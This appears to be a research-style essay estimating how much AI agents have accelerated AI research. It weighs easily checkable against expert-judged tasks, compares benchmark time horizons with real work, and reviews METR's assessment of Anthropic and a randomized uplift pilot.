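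The low rate shows that an automatic check does not make a task easy. Fast inference code has to work within the limits of particular chips and fit into a large existing system, and a check can only reject bad attempts. AlphaEvolve could make thousands of attempts at one small function, while an agent handling a researcher's request may have time for only a few tries at a large change. Wei's verifier's law covers only tasks that are solvable as well as easy to verify, so inference code could still follow it once models are good enough. But this means we can't use a list of checkable tasks to predict when AI will do them.

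Both figures count successes without showing how long the tasks were, so differences in length may explain some of the gap. Anyone estimating p for a team should therefore use a separate success rate for each kind of work rather than assume that all checkable work speeds up by the same factor.

Interviews inside OpenAI, however, suggest that agents may be starting to contribute ideas. Researchers there still criticised their agents' judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they were asked about, but said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped to produce key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. Agents may therefore have progressed from testing ideas to having them in pretraining, the stage where testing is easiest because the score takes the fewest resources to obtain and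 is the most predictable.

### Benchmark tasks against real ones

The technology writer Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He compared the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time in real use with the length expected from METR's chart for a model of the same ability. The benchmark figure was 33 times as long for OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long for Google's. For the strongest models available on September 1, his extrapolation gave 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, so the internal figure was about 12 minutes.

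He attributes part of the gap to selection. Designers of automatically scored benchmarks have to choose tasks that a program can mark as success or failure, and those tend to be cleaner than real work. If so, a forecast that extends the benchmark trend to all of research generalizes from only the tasks that a program can check.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Suppose that 15% of researchers' requests are impossible, too vague, or misjudged by the classifier. An agent then has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If 20% are like that, it has to succeed at all the others, and its measured horizon falls to almost nothing, however able it is. METR noted in January that faulty tasks in a benchmark would have the same effect on a 99% threshold. Critics have raised the problem of impossible tasks with Naam, who discusses it in his article.

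His benchmark figures are also extrapolated from capability index scores. In November, METR measured a time horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and a model's horizon at 80% is always shorter. His figure of 26.7 hours at 80% therefore looks high, at least for public models.

At the 50% threshold the gap is smaller but still large. An agent that finishes 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks has a horizon of very roughly two to three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. OpenAI also found that its models did worse on its employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret this. Real tasks are harder to check than benchmark tasks, and they also come with incomplete instructions and years of accumulated code. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

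### How much faster Anthropic's progress became

A laboratory's overall pace gives another way to estimate the share. If AI has made research as a whole faster, the bottleneck formula sets a minimum for how much of the work it must have touched:

share that sped up ≥ 1 − 1 ÷ overall speed-up

METR spent 11 weeks on this question at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal benchmark results, training computation, staffing and surveys, and interviewing about 15 employees. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as they had earlier, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

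Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the change, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

Taking 80% of the extra 0.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. By the formula, AI must have accelerated at least 42% of the work, and this minimum ranges from 29% to 59% across the confidence interval. The estimate assumes that benchmark progress is proportional to research done, which may not hold if each gain takes more work than the last.

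The 1.7 figure also reduces an apparent conflict between METR's doubling and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. The *System Card* stated in September that the company's measures did not show a sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI, whereas METR's doubling also counted the part of the increase that AI did not cause.

The 42% is the share of work that AI accelerated, not the share that programs can judge. A researcher who drafts a plan with Claude's help may finish sooner and still have to decide whether the plan is any good. Anthropic's own delegation index, a narrower measure, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The index weights tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.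 If that 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, research would have sped up by a factor of only 1.35. If METR's estimate is right, the rest of the acceleration came from work that people still led or from growth in delegation after August.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Its stated aim was to keep confidential information from other AI developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

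METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis could have helped estimate the checkable share by showing whether choosing questions and interpreting results were already taking up more of researchers' time, as the formula predicts.

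Mowshowitz considers the doubling unsurprising and notes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, who extended the trend in Anthropic's delegation index and arrived at Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This extension deserves attention because the index is a direct estimate of the share of work that is automated. But it assumes that the remaining work is like the work already delegated. If researchers first delegated the tasks that were easiest to check, the rest will be harder to delegate and the index should level off before 100%. Seven months of data is too little to show whether it will.

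### An experiment that could isolate checkability

All the evidence so far is observational, so differences in tasks, people and computation affect the results. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a less thoroughly reviewed note published on November 30, pilots a cleaner design. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run as fast as possible. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

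Because assignment was random, the difference comes from the models, apart from chance. But the pilot compares two AI models, so it does not show how much either helps over working alone. Performance on the task could be measured with a timer, so it is among the easiest kinds of research to check. If work like this made up 60% of a laboratory's effort and the rest did not change, upgrading the model would make the laboratory's work as a whole about 1.4 times as fast.

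The same design could test the checkable-work argument directly. METR could give two groups a task scored by a timer, and two other groups a task of similar length that only experts can judge, such as explaining why a training method fails. If the newer model saved much more time on the timer-scored task, and several other pairs of tasks gave the same result, checkability would be the likely reason. The experts' marks would be noisy, so the expert-judged half would need many more participants.
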